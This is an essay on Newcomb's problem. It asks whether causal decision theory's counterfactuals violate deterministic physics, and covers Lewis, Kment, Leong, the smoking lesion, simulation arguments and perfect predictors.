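The web essay *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* makes the complaint about the laws using an example with deterministic robots. A robot, Hal, shoots and kills a man, Adam. If Hal hadn't killed him, something physical would have been different. A car might have hit Hal, his trigger finger might have jammed, or his program might have forbidden the shot. Which difference we should imagine depends on what we want to know. To judge whether Hal is to blame, we need to imagine a world in which he deliberately holds his fire, and in that world his program or his surroundings must have been different.

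Another robot, Chell, follows CDT and faces the two boxes. One of her two choices doesn't follow from her present state. To imagine making it, she must suppose either that something about her or her surroundings was different, or that she breaks the laws of physics. CDT holds everything before the choice fixed, so she can't suppose that her program was different. Nor can she suppose that the laws were different, because her choice doesn't cause them to change. The essay concludes that Chell has to imagine the same past, the same laws and a different choice, which is a contradiction.

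This doesn't work against Lewis, whose imagined world obeys its own laws and is therefore consistent. Hal's case doesn't settle the matter either, because if the right world depends on the question, a two-boxer can say that questions about what to do require a fixed past. But the essay does raise a difficulty for causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist holds the scan fixed because her choice has no causal influence on it. Her choice doesn't causally influence the laws of nature either, so by the same reasoning she should hold them fixed too, but under determinism she can't hold both fixed.

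Kment develops this thought into a principle he calls Fixity. If you are certain of some fact, and certain that your decision doesn't causally affect it, you should remain certain of it when you suppose that you take any of your options. He counts the laws of nature among the unaffected facts, and calls it "wishful thinking" to dwell on worlds where such facts don't hold.

The toy machine is certain of its own rule and of how the scanner works, and its choice affects neither. Fixity therefore requires the machine to hold both fixed when it evaluates its options. Together they guarantee that the opaque box is full if the machine one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. Kment calls a case with this structure Pre-Determined Newcomb and says that you should one-box in it.

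Fixity also gives a reason to keep the rule and change the switch. The machine is certain of the rule but doesn't know S, so supposing that the switch was at 1 contradicts nothing it is certain of. Supposing that it broke its rule would. If the machine could see that its switch was at 0, this reason would no longer apply, because it would be certain of both the rule and S and couldn't suppose that it one-boxed without giving up one of them.

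Kment responds to the argument from dominance by saying that you should evaluate each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. If they allow the machine to one-box, the switch is at 1 and the box is certainly full. If they allow it to two-box, the switch is at 0 and the box is certainly empty. On this view, dominance reasoning is reliable only when the probability of a full box is the same under both assumptions, and here it drops from 1 to 0. Newcomb's problem alone gives a committed two-boxer little reason to accept this diagnosis, but Kment draws independent evidence against the dominance principle from bets about the past.

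### A different past without backward causation

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, gives a more informal version of the objection in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*. Suppose an agent is the kind that goes left, and we want to imagine it going right. If we change only the decision and what follows from it, the agent remains the left-going kind until the last moment and then "magically" goes right. Leong doubts the value of considering a counterfactual that is inconsistent with our laws of physics.

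In a 2019 post he had named the two ways of imagining a different choice. A decision counterfactual changes the choice and keeps everything before it the same, as CDT does. A raw counterfactual is a history that is consistent throughout. For the toy machine, the two lawful rows are raw counterfactuals, and CDT produces the other two by changing only the choice.

Leong thought that decision counterfactuals approximated raw ones and were much easier to work with, since nobody can calculate how the whole past would have to differ for you to order tea instead of coffee. The approximation fails when a past consistent with the other choice would also have to change something in the environment that affects the payoff, such as a brain scanner's reading. I think this is the most useful part of his account, because it explains how CDT could give good advice almost everywhere and still go wrong here.

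Critics often say that one-boxers must believe in backward causation, as if choosing at ten could move the switch at nine. Leong answers that the backward step is in how we construct the imagined history, not in the events of that history. To imagine the machine one-boxing, we start from the choice, infer that the switch must have been at 1, and add that to the history. In the finished history, the switch is at 1 at nine, the scanner fills the box, and the machine takes one box at ten, so every cause comes before its effect. If someone wants to call a difference between the pasts of two such histories "backward causation", Leong is willing to accept the name and ask what is wrong with it.

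A two-boxer can agree with all of this. It shows that the one-boxer needn't hold a strange belief about time, but it doesn't establish that histories built in this way should guide choices. Leong's case for that further claim relies on the intuition that a counterfactual should be something that could have happened. He admits that this notion is unclear and that he has no complete theory of counterfactuals.

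Leong has also withdrawn some of his earlier views. The 2019 post proposed erasing information about what the agent will do until more than one consistent history is left, and then comparing the histories. He no longer endorses this erasure model, although he still thinks the post has interesting ideas about Newcomb-like problems. He also doesn't think that the Prediction Problem, a variant that was his first attempt at the subject, tells us which decision theory is best. He still holds that an imagined choice may come with a different past.

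The demand for consistency also causes trouble for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares treat your decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function and ask you to suppose that it gives a different output. Leong pointed out in 2019 that if the function actually outputs "two-box", a different output is impossible in a stricter sense than a broken law of nature is. *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* originally presented its own method, which changes the agent's initial state, as the reasoning behind FDT. The paper later corrected this, since Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine the function giving a different output.

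### The student and the exam

The objection can sound like fatalism, the view that there is no point in deliberating because the outcome is already fixed. Leong distinguishes the two with the example of another student who sees no point in studying. This student believes that the universe is deterministic. He concludes that the result of his exam on Friday has been fixed since the beginning of time, so he may as well go to the beach.

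The result may well be fixed, but so is whether he studies, and the result is fixed partly through his studying. Leong distinguishes two views of the situation. In "raw reality" (a different idea from his raw counterfactuals) there is one history, and the student does the one thing he does. In "augmented reality" we add imagined histories to give him options. In one he studies and passes, and in the other he goes to the beach and fails. The student mistakenly takes the single fixed result from raw reality and attaches it to both choices in augmented reality.

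The objection from the past brain state doesn't make this mistake. A fatalist thinks that the outcome will be the same whatever you do, while the critic of CDT thinks that one choice goes with a million dollars and the other with a thousand. Leong adds that if an imagined history can have a different future from the actual one, he sees no reason why it can't have a different past.

But CDT also gives the student the right advice, using a history that breaks the laws of nature. Suppose his brain state on Monday determines that he will go to the beach. Under CDT, he imagines a small miracle that sends him to the library instead, and he passes. He also passes if we imagine a lawful past in which he had a more studious brain on Monday. The miracle makes no difference to the advice because Monday's brain state affects the result only through his behaviour. But suppose the examiner scanned his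 brain on Monday and fixed his mark from the scan. Then he fails if a miracle sends him to the library, but passes if he studies because he had the more studious brain on Monday.

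## How do defenders of causal decision theory answer the objection?

Causal decision theorists mostly concede that the choice they imagine breaks the actual laws of nature. But they deny that this makes the choice impossible or makes CDT's comparison a bad guide to action.

### Are you able to take the other option?

The world Lewis imagines is consistent because it obeys its own laws. A critic can still object that your options are supposed to be things you can do. If one-boxing would require violating the laws of nature, and nobody can violate them, one-boxing doesn't seem to be an option.

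Lewis dealt with a similar question in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), an essay on free will. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen had argued, in what is known as the consequence argument, that under determinism nobody could have acted differently without a power over the past or the laws, which nobody has. Suppose a woman living under deterministic laws kept her hand on her desk. Lewis thought she was able to raise it, and that if she had, some event would have broken a law. But he denied that she was able to break a law, which would mean doing something that either broke a law itself or caused another event to break one. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would have that ability. If the woman had raised her hand, the law-breaking event, a small miracle, would have happened in her brain a moment earlier. Her hand would then have gone up in accordance with the laws, and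 its movement would not have caused the miracle.

On this account, you are able to one-box even if your past brain state leads to two-boxing. Reaching for one box is an ordinary movement that would neither be a miracle nor cause one.

Pruss (2010) objects to how Lewis draws this distinction. The laws forbid a neuron to fire only under certain prior conditions, so its firing alone doesn't falsify a law. If Lewis insists that an event breaks a law only when it is sufficient by itself for a violation, he has missed what we mean by "breaking a law". The paper gives the example of Samuel, a citizen of Uruguay, where, as Pruss understands it, failing to vote is illegal. We would say that Samuel breaks the law by not voting, even though not voting is illegal only for someone in his position. A critic of CDT could likewise say that one-boxing with a two-boxing brain breaks a law of nature.

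Lewis could answer that the miracle is over by the time you reach for the box. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, partly supports him. She denies that acting freely in a deterministic world requires an ability to perform miracles. But she also argues that Lewis's own view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we have this ability, and that he needs a broadly conditional account of abilities to do so.

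These difficulties don't bring back the charge of contradiction. The critic would do better to borrow Lewis's distinction and say that you can do something such that, if you did it, yesterday's scan would have been different, but that you cannot change yesterday's scan. That is no stranger than Lewis's claim about the laws. Each side then has a consistent history in which you one-box, and we still need a reason to base the decision on one history rather than the other.

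Nelson reaches a similar conclusion about free will in *Breakin' the Law*. He thinks the appeal to law-breaking answers the consequence argument but not the strongest argument that determinism takes away our control. In Newcomb's problem, the worry about control becomes a worry about relevance. You can't bring about the miracle, so it is unclear why you should care what you would get if one occurred.

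### Weighting the possible brain states

CDT takes the past brain state into account through the agent's credence about it, though critics sometimes say otherwise. The toy machine's switch at nine o'clock settles both its choice and the contents of the box. Suppose the machine knows that 80% of machines like it have the switch at 1. Its credence q that its own switch is at 1 should then start at 0.8, which makes one-boxing worth $800,000 and two-boxing $801,000. If it knows that only 20% have the switch at 1, q should start at 0.2, and both values fall by $600,000, to $200,000 and $201,000.

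What a causal decision theorist won't do is let the supposed choice change q. Fusco states the rule formally. If you are certain that a state is causally independent of your acts, then your credence in it under the supposition that you do A is the same as your credence in it now:

Pᴬ(S) = P(S)

Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Lewis thought it essential to use unconditional credences here. The critic instead wants q to be 1 when the machine supposes that it one-boxes and 0 when it supposes that it two-boxes.

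An advantage of CDT is that it gives you no reason to avoid learning what the predictor found. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and someone offers to show you the scan result before you choose. If you follow CDT, you will take both boxes whatever you learn. If you follow EDT, you will take one box if you don't know the contents but both if you do, as in the game with transparent boxes. A good predictor will have foreseen this, so you can expect about $11,000 if you look and $990,000 if you don't. By EDT's standard, you should therefore pay up to $979,000 to stay ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

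But the critic objected to the pairs that break the machine's rule, not to the omission of the brain state from the calculation. An average over brain states still includes those pairs.

### How the weights move while you deliberate

The weights do change as you make up your mind. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses a different betting puzzle, but his point applies here. If you trust the predictor, your credence about the prediction is tied to your credence about your own choice. Let c be your credence that you will one-box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time,

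q = 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c)

| Credence that you will one-box (c) | Credence that the box is full (q) | U(one-box) | U(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.892 | $892,000 | $893,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied deliberation as a process of this kind. You calculate the expected utilities, become more confident that you will take the option that looks better, and calculate again with your new credences. You stop when another round would change nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better on every row, so someone who starts on the top row moves down the table until she is sure she will two-box.

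As she moves towards two-boxing, the value of that option falls from $893,000 to $11,000. She can foresee this fall, but CDT doesn't count it against deciding to two-box. Joyce (2009) says openly in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that agents should choose acts that cause good outcomes, even when those acts indicate bad outcomes they don't cause.

Deliberation weakens the complaint about imaginary payoffs. When the toy machine's credence was 0.5, nearly all of the $501,000 for two-boxing came from an outcome that no such machine ever gets. Once a machine with its switch at 0 has finished deliberating, it is certain that it will two-box, so q is 0 and CDT values two-boxing at $1,000, which is what the machine will receive. The impossible pair now affects only the value of the option it has rejected.

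Schwarz asks what you would have believed if, at this stage, you had taken only the opaque box. He thinks it is defensible to say that you would have knowingly taken an empty box, because you already know that it is empty, rather than that you would have expected a million and been astonished to find nothing. On this view you can be almost certain that the predictor is right and still suppose, for the sake of comparison, that it was wrong. Schwarz admits that the answer isn't obvious. It makes the two-boxer's reasoning no longer seem confused, but someone who thinks that only lawful histories should count will still want to know why one-boxing is assigned a value that no one-boxer receives.

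Another worry is that an agent who knows this much about her own brain may have nothing left to decide. Some philosophers have held that you can't deliberate about an act while predicting it. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that your beliefs about an act you can perform immediately are closely tied to its causes, so by deciding you can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. If a technician tells you that 99% of people with your scan two-box, you can still decide to one-box and then be confident that you will.

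This works well when the past brain state leaves room for doubt. It doesn't help a toy machine that learns that its switch was at 0, because the machine is also certain of its rule. Unless it first doubted the rule, no decision could make it reasonable for the machine to expect to one-box.

### The smoking lesion

Causal decision theorists can also point out that people routinely imagine acting differently without imagining different causes for the act. Suppose you prefer vanilla ice cream and wonder whether to have chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that you shouldn't imagine you would prefer chocolate if you chose it. Otherwise, you would imagine enjoying whichever flavour you picked, and your actual preference would give you no guidance.

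The standard example is the smoking lesion. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. You don't know whether you have the lesion.

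Suppose that 90% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of non-smokers do. The chance of cancer is then 89.2% among smokers and 10.8% among non-smokers. If we simply put these figures into EDT's formula, smoking has a value of $109,000 and abstaining $892,000. CDT uses the same chance of cancer for both options, because smoking doesn't affect that chance, so it values smoking $1,000 higher. Most people agree with CDT here, because giving up cigarettes won't remove the lesion if you have it.

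To compare the case with the objection from the past brain state, suppose the correlation is perfect. Everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and nobody without it smokes or gets cancer.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden earlier state | A brain that leads to two-boxing | The lesion |
| Small gain from the act | $1,000 | The pleasure of smoking |
| Large loss from the earlier state | No million | Cancer |
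| What CDT imagines | One-boxing with a two-boxing brain | Abstaining with the lesion |
| What backtracking consistency requires | One-boxing with a one-boxing brain | Abstaining without the lesion |

If an imagined choice should count only when it comes with a past that leads to it, then you should compare smoking and having cancer with abstaining and not having cancer, and you should abstain. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd needs to explain why the same requirement is reasonable when the hidden state is a brain state.

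An evidentialist has one well-known explanation, the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, you can notice whether you have the craving. Once you know, smoking may tell you nothing further about the lesion:

P(lesion | craving and smoking) = P(lesion | craving)

EDT then allows you to smoke. But the philosopher Ellery Eells used the same reasoning to argue that EDT recommends two-boxing. Your beliefs and desires produce your choice, and the predictor relies on them. Since you already know what they are, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box. To resist this argument, a one-boxer must say that the scanner detects something you can't, which is plausible for a brain scan. According to the encyclopedia, Simon Huttegger, who further developed the reconciliation of the two theories, accepts that they may disagree when the predictor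 knows more than you do about how you decide. But a lesion could also cause smoking without any craving that you could notice, and then the tickle defence doesn't show that EDT allows you to smoke.

### Is the brain more tightly linked to the choice?

Chris Leong, whose defence of consistent counterfactuals came up earlier, accepts that the two problems look alike and tries to explain why we treat them differently. He assumes that the lesion lies outside the part of the brain that makes decisions and influences it by releasing hormones. We can imagine the hormones failing to arrive, which contradicts the story but is physically consistent. A mismatch between your brain and your decision is much harder to imagine. We could add a chip that takes the brain's output and makes the final choice, but then we would hardly be discussing the same problem.

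Leong also thinks that the parts of a story have purposes. The brain is there to make the decision, and the predictor is there to predict it, so cutting either link seems to spoil the problem. The lesion is there both to influence behaviour and to cause cancer, so it still has a purpose if we remove its influence on behaviour. He concludes that the right counterfactual depends partly on the physical situation and partly on social and linguistic conventions about what counts as the same problem.

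This explains well why the cases feel different, but it doesn't justify a different rule. Under deterministic laws, the hormones can fail to arrive only if a miracle stops them or something else in the past was different, such as a blocked blood vessel. If we may add a blocked vessel, we may also add a noise in the street that reached you after the scan and changed your mind. Both changes give a lawful history with the same hidden state but a different choice.

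We can also vary only the tightness of the link. Suppose surgeons discover that the lesion is inside the circuits people use to decide whether to smoke. By Leong's test, we should now keep the link, so a person who had reason to smoke before the discovery now has reason to abstain, even though abstaining does no more for her health than before. Or suppose the predictor scans a gland whose hormones sway your choice. By the same test, the link is now loose enough to cut, so you should two-box, even if the prediction is as reliable as ever. It is hard to see why the position of a gland should matter so much when your choice has the same effect on the outcome in both cases.

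How tightly the brain state is linked to the choice may matter indirectly, because it affects how strong the evidence is. A scanner that reads everything involved in your decision could remain accurate whatever you thought about, including decision theory, but a lesion that only adds a craving might stop being correlated with smoking once people reason about it. Among people who abstain because they have read an argument about lesions, the lesion may be as common as it is among smokers. Abstaining for that reason wouldn't then be evidence that you lack the lesion, and an evidentialist could smoke. But the story can stipulate that the correlation holds however people reason, and in that case the difference between the scanner and the lesion disappears.

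A theory can still distinguish the cases in another way. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but gives the causal answer in Solomon's Problem, a puzzle structured like the smoking lesion, by representing the agent as a computational process whose output may be correlated with other processes. The parity argument therefore doesn't refute every argument for one-boxing. But it counts heavily against backtracking consistency as a general rule, because a one-boxer who says that you may smoke has to imagine someone abstaining despite having a lesion that leads people to smoke.

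### Before and after the scan

Causal decision theorists can also recommend becoming a one-boxer while there is still time to affect what the scanner finds.

| When | What happens | What your act can affect | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | You form or change your dispositions | The scan, the box and your later choice | Become a reliable one-boxer |
| Tuesday | The predictor scans you and fills the box or leaves it empty | | |
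| Wednesday morning | You deliberate | Your choice | Decide to take both boxes |
| Wednesday noon | You choose | What you take home | Take both boxes |

Suppose that on Monday you can buy a pill that will make you one-box on Wednesday, and that the predictor is 99% reliable with or without it. If you would otherwise two-box, the pill raises your expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. Because the pill causes this increase, under CDT you should pay up to $979,000 for it. On Wednesday you would have reason to pay anything less than $1,000 for an antidote. But if you were going to take the antidote, the scanner would probably have detected that too, so the pill is worth buying only if its effect lasts.

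The abstract of *The Newcomb Problem* calls two-boxing the rational option and divides the problem at the same point. While the predictor is still gathering its information, you should commit to one-boxing. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares this to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a fortune if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and you get the money before it is time to drink. You have an excellent reason to form the intention but none to carry it out, and it is doubtful whether you can sincerely intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do.

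Neal says Newcomb's problem must give you ample time to think after the predictor fills the box, because any thinking you do earlier might influence the prediction. He dismisses a proposal to build the predictor from brain activity that comes 350 to 400 milliseconds before people are aware of their decisions, because it would leave you less than half a second to choose.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger deny that we can divide a decision in this way. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through can't affect the ball's flight, because the ball has already left the club, but a golfer who planned to stop her arms at impact would swing badly. They think a rational person's intentions must also be consistent over time, which links her choice to the prediction through a common cause. Neal answers that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. The golf comparison also seems to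 suit the two-boxer. It explains why you shouldn't plan on Monday to switch, but a golfer with a good reason to stop her swing loses nothing by stopping once the ball is in the air.

CDT says that on Monday you should pay to become someone who will ignore its advice on Wednesday. This doesn't by itself show that CDT is defective, because no theory of choice can always recommend that you keep following it. A predictor could reward people for being disposed to break any rule of rational choice. As we saw, EDT has the same problem when the boxes are transparent. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* gives a more general explanation of such mismatches between earlier and later advice. Evaluating a whole plan treats you as if you controlled all your choices at once, but at each moment you directly control only the present one.

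So the change of advice is coherent, but it is little help to someone who first hears about the predictor on Wednesday. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a predictor that works from your DNA at birth. CDT would never give you a reason to become a one-boxer because of that predictor. An EDT-style evaluation of policies still favours one-boxing, since people who one-box tend to have had the right DNA. The critic's objection was about the choice on Wednesday. The different advice that CDT would have given on Monday explains how a two-boxer could have got rich, but it doesn't defend the comparison she makes with the boxes in front of her.

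### If the prediction is a simulation of you

Your choice on Wednesday could still cause the million to be there if the predictor works by running a simulation of you that thinks as you do. In that case, you can't tell whether you are the person at the table or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, your choice determines whether the predictor fills the box.

Cooper and colleagues work out the result for an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or real. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is real.

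0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and it takes very little doubt to produce this result. If s is your credence that you are the simulation, one-boxing is better whenever

1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

which means whenever s is greater than 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

Neal thinks only a simulation of your thoughts could make the prediction nearly perfect, and he endorses one-boxing in that case. He grants that some people will think such a simulation violates the conditions of Newcomb's problem. In his more realistic scenarios, the predictor relies on statistical patterns, and Neal says you should take both boxes even though the predictor is right often enough for EDT to favour one-boxing.

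The calculation also assumes that a simulated you would care how much money the real you receives. If the simulation cares only about itself and expects the predictor to switch it off, it gains nothing by one-boxing, so if you are unsure whether you are the simulation, you should take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues consider extending the idea to predictions that involve no literal simulation, on the grounds that anything that will act exactly as you do should count as a copy of you. They prove that suitable beliefs about where you are can make CDT agree with the best policy in a wide range of cases. But they also find cases where the prediction depends discontinuously on your policy and no reasonable theory of such beliefs always produces that agreement.

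Whether this applies to the brain-reader depends on what the predictor does after the scan. Neal doubts that a reading of your brain state would be enough by itself for a highly reliable prediction. The predictor would also have to work out what such a brain will do, and for a human brain that might mean simulating its thoughts. The toy machine's scanner only reads one switch and fills the box accordingly, without simulating any of the machine's reasoning. If the machine is deliberating, it can therefore be sure that it isn't inside the scanner, so under CDT it should still take both boxes.

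## Does it matter that the predictor is perfect?

The toy machine's scanner never makes a mistake, whereas the human predictor was right 99% of the time in most of the calculations. Some philosophers think a perfect predictor should change your choice even if a nearly perfect one shouldn't. But people call a predictor perfect for different reasons, and not all of those reasons support the objection from the past brain state.

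### A perfect record, certainty and a settled choice

In Nozick's story, the predictor has never been wrong as far as you know, and you conclude that it is almost certainly right about you too. But even a perfect record can't make you certain. Suppose you start out thinking that every level of reliability from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After 100 correct predictions in a row, you should be 101/102 confident in the next one, or about 99%. After 10,000 in a row, you should be about 99.99% confident.

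A stronger assumption is that you are certain the prediction is right this time. This concerns your credences and leaves open how the predictor works. In Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick pointed out that decisions can be predictable even if determinism is false. The predictor might be "seeing ahead" in time, in a universe where the future is as real as the past.

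The predictor may also read a state that, together with the laws of nature, settles your choice. You could still be uncertain that its prediction is right, because you might not know that your brain is deterministic, or the scanner might sometimes misread it. Nozick added that determinism doesn't guarantee predictability even in principle, since the laws might fix events in a way that no computation could work out.

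| What is perfect | Would the other choice have to break a law? | Are you certain that choice and prediction match? |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's record so far | Not necessarily | No |
| Your confidence in this prediction | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The link from your past brain state to your choice | Yes, if that state stays the same | Only if you also know about the link and trust the scanner completely |

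The objection from the past brain state requires that your choice be settled. It doesn't require a perfect scanner, since it still applied when the toy machine's scanner sometimes misread the switch. A perfect record isn't enough either, because a predictor could have one even if chance events in your brain left both choices open. For the objection to guide you, you must also believe that your choice is settled, and Kment thinks that whether you should follow EDT or CDT depends on this belief.

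### If you had chosen otherwise

Since two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under CDT whatever your credence that the box is full, the predictor's reliability can't change that advantage. EDT's advantage for one-boxing does grow with reliability, but it grows smoothly:

| Reliability | Two-boxing is ahead under CDT by | One-boxing is ahead under EDT by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 90% | $1,000 | $799,000 |
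| 99% | $1,000 | $979,000 |
| 99.999% | $1,000 | $998,980 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $999,000 |

With a 100% accurate predictor, a two-boxer has to say, as Carl did, that the predictor would have been wrong if she were to take only the opaque box. She accepts the same counterfactual about a predictor that is right 60% of the time, whenever its prediction is correct, so accepting it need not express doubt about the predictor, though it can sound that way.

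Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, uses an example to separate what you know from what is inevitable. You can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle who sees the future tells you that you will take the $1. You should still take the $100. If you take the $1, you may have known in advance that you would, but if you had taken the $100, the oracle would have told you something else or been wrong. Gallow thinks that as you form the intention to take the $100, you should lose confidence in the prophecy. Newcomb's predictor is easier to keep trusting, because it hasn't told you what it predicted. Whichever way you decide, you can remain certain that it is right, and that it would have been wrong only if you had made the other choice.

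### Two outcomes with probability zero

If you are certain that the prediction is right, you give no credence to leaving with $1,001,000 or with nothing. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* marks both outcomes "Impossible" in its table for an infallible predictor. Yet the dominance argument uses both, because it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and $1,000 with nothing.

Several philosophers think this settles the case of a perfect predictor. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagines a professor whose predictions are never wrong. Leslie thinks the only rational policy is then to take just the opaque box. You could carry it to the bank without looking inside, because you would know it held the million. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) makes God the predictor and argues that a properly constructed payoff table supports one-boxing.

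But a payoff can matter to a decision even if you are certain that you won't receive it. You are certain that you won't burn your hand in a fire today, and the burn is still an excellent reason to keep your hand out. The critic will answer that the burn is certain if you put your hand in, whereas finding the box empty has probability zero even if you one-box. That difference is real, but it is a difference in probabilities conditional on the act, which EDT uses and CDT rejects. So a causal decision theorist needs some other reason to ignore the two outcomes in which the predictor is wrong.

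Fischer (2001) argues, without using probabilities, that the answer depends on whether the predictor could have been wrong. He calls a predictor inerrant if it is always right in fact but could have been wrong, and infallible if it is right in every possible world. He also assumes that you can do something only if it could follow the actual past exactly as it was. If the predictor is merely inerrant, either choice could follow that past, whatever the prediction was, so two-boxing dominates. If it is infallible and predicted that you would two-box, no possible world combines that prediction with one-boxing, so two-boxing is your only option and therefore your best one. The same is true of one-boxing if the predictor expected that, so neither choice dominates. You don't know which choice is open to you, and you are far better off in the world where you one-box, so Fischer recommends one-boxing.

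Jordan Howard Sobel, who had published *Infallible predictors* (1988), recommends two-boxing with an inerrant predictor but rejects Fischer's conclusion about an infallible one. He raises two objections in a later book, which Fischer was reviewing. The first is that talk of a rational choice is out of place if you know that only one choice is possible. Sobel compares this to knowing that one of two doors is sealed shut, but not which. He thinks that you can't deliberate about which door to leave by, and can only wonder which one will open and hope that it leads to the better prize. He also argues that by Fischer's own principle, whatever you do should count as rational, because nothing else was open to you.

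Fischer answers that making a choice doesn't require having a choice. You can still ask which door you have more reason to choose, even if one of them won't open. Nozick had made a related point in Gardner's column about readers who thought that near-perfect prediction ruled out free choice. He found the argument hard to make, because what the predictor predicts appears to be a choice. (Fischer had once credited Nozick with suggesting the contrast between the two kinds of predictor, but accepted Sobel's correction that Nozick never explicitly discussed it.)

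Sobel's second objection is harder to answer. Fischer's argument shows that two-boxing no longer dominates. But to justify one-boxing, he compares two worlds with different pasts and picks the better one, and a causal decision theorist objects to that comparison.

A deterministic brain scanner isn't infallible in Fischer's sense either. In Lewis's world with the small miracle, you one-box after the scan predicted two-boxing, so the scanner is wrong in at least one possible world. Fischer's argument would apply to the scanner only if we ignored worlds that break the actual laws, and the dispute over the past brain state is largely about whether to ignore them.

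### From 99.999% to 100%

Leslie notes that many people would two-box if there were the slightest chance of a wrong prediction. Someone who agrees with them and also accepts Leslie's advice about the perfect professor will take both boxes when the predictor is 99.999% accurate and one box when it is 100% accurate. The two predictors differ by one expected error in 100,000 predictions, and neither EDT nor CDT can justify switching because of it. Under EDT, removing that error adds $10 to the value of one-boxing and takes $10 from the value of two-boxing. Under CDT, it makes no difference to the comparison.

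*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* calls a predictor infallible if it is certainly correct in fact. It argues that giving infallibility any special importance is irrational and reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. People tend to overvalue certainty, and will often pay more to remove the last 1% of a risk than to cut the same risk from 50% to 49%.

A one-boxer can use continuity against a two-boxer who makes an exception for the perfect predictor. If you would take one box when the predictor is 100% accurate, you should do the same at 99.999%, and it is hard to see at what lower accuracy you should switch to taking both. A two-boxer can run the argument in the other direction. You should take both boxes when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, and no small improvement in its accuracy changes what your choice causes, so you should still take both at 100%.

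Continuity therefore counts against people who switch at perfection, whichever choice they started from, but it doesn't show which choice is right. EDT also switches, when the predictor is 50.05% reliable, but the two options have equal expected value there, so the switch involves no jump in value. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, regard high reliability as a way to dramatise the problem, not an essential part of it. At 51%, EDT already favours one-boxing, with an expected value of $510,000 against $491,000 for two-boxing, though fewer people may find that advice obvious.

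The argument also challenges the objection from the past brain state. Suppose a random event in your brain has a one-in-a-million chance of reversing the choice your past brain state would otherwise produce. One-boxing after a two-boxing brain state is then very unlikely, but it breaks no law. If the critic objected to CDT only because its imagined history was unlawful, this tiny chance removes his objection and he must accept two-boxing. If he still recommends one-boxing, his reason must depend on something that comes in degrees, most obviously how strong the evidence is that your choice gives about the box.

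A perfect record might still make one-boxing reasonable for a causal decision theorist, by making her suspect that her choice influences what is in the box. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) say in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that they would take both boxes if they were sure there was no influence, and only one if they couldn't rule it out. As with the suspicion that you are a simulation, a credence of just over 0.1% that your choice determines the contents is enough to make one-boxing better under CDT. After thousands of predictions without an error, you might well give that much credence to a trick. This could explain part of the appeal of one-boxing with a perfect predictor, but the reasoning requires you to doubt the story's stipulation that the contents don't depend on your choice.

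### A brain scan and a crystal ball

Suppose a crystal ball replaces the scanner. Yesterday it showed an image of the choice you are about to make, and a machine filled the box if the image showed you taking only that box. If the ball is exactly as accurate as the scanner, EDT treats them alike. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that those events cause. If the ball works this way, though, your choice causes the image, and the image causes the machine to fill the box or leave it empty.

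With A for your choice, S for the prediction and M for the million, the equations are now

S = A, M = S

If your choice influences the prediction backwards in time, an intervention on the choice changes both the prediction and the contents of the box. One-boxing then gets you $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets you $1,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing. The backward influence also makes the backtracking counterfactual "If you had two-boxed, yesterday's image would have been different" a causal one. With the brain scan, however, your past brain state causes both the choice and the prediction, so changing the choice alone leaves the box as it was.

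CDT sometimes treats news from the future the same way as a prediction. Gallow describes two boxes, Lefty and Righty. A predictor that you are certain is accurate put $100 in each box if it expected you to take Lefty and $10 in each if it expected you to take Righty. EDT requires you to take Lefty, even if doing so costs up to $90. Under CDT you have no reason to prefer either box, because switching would not change the amount you find.

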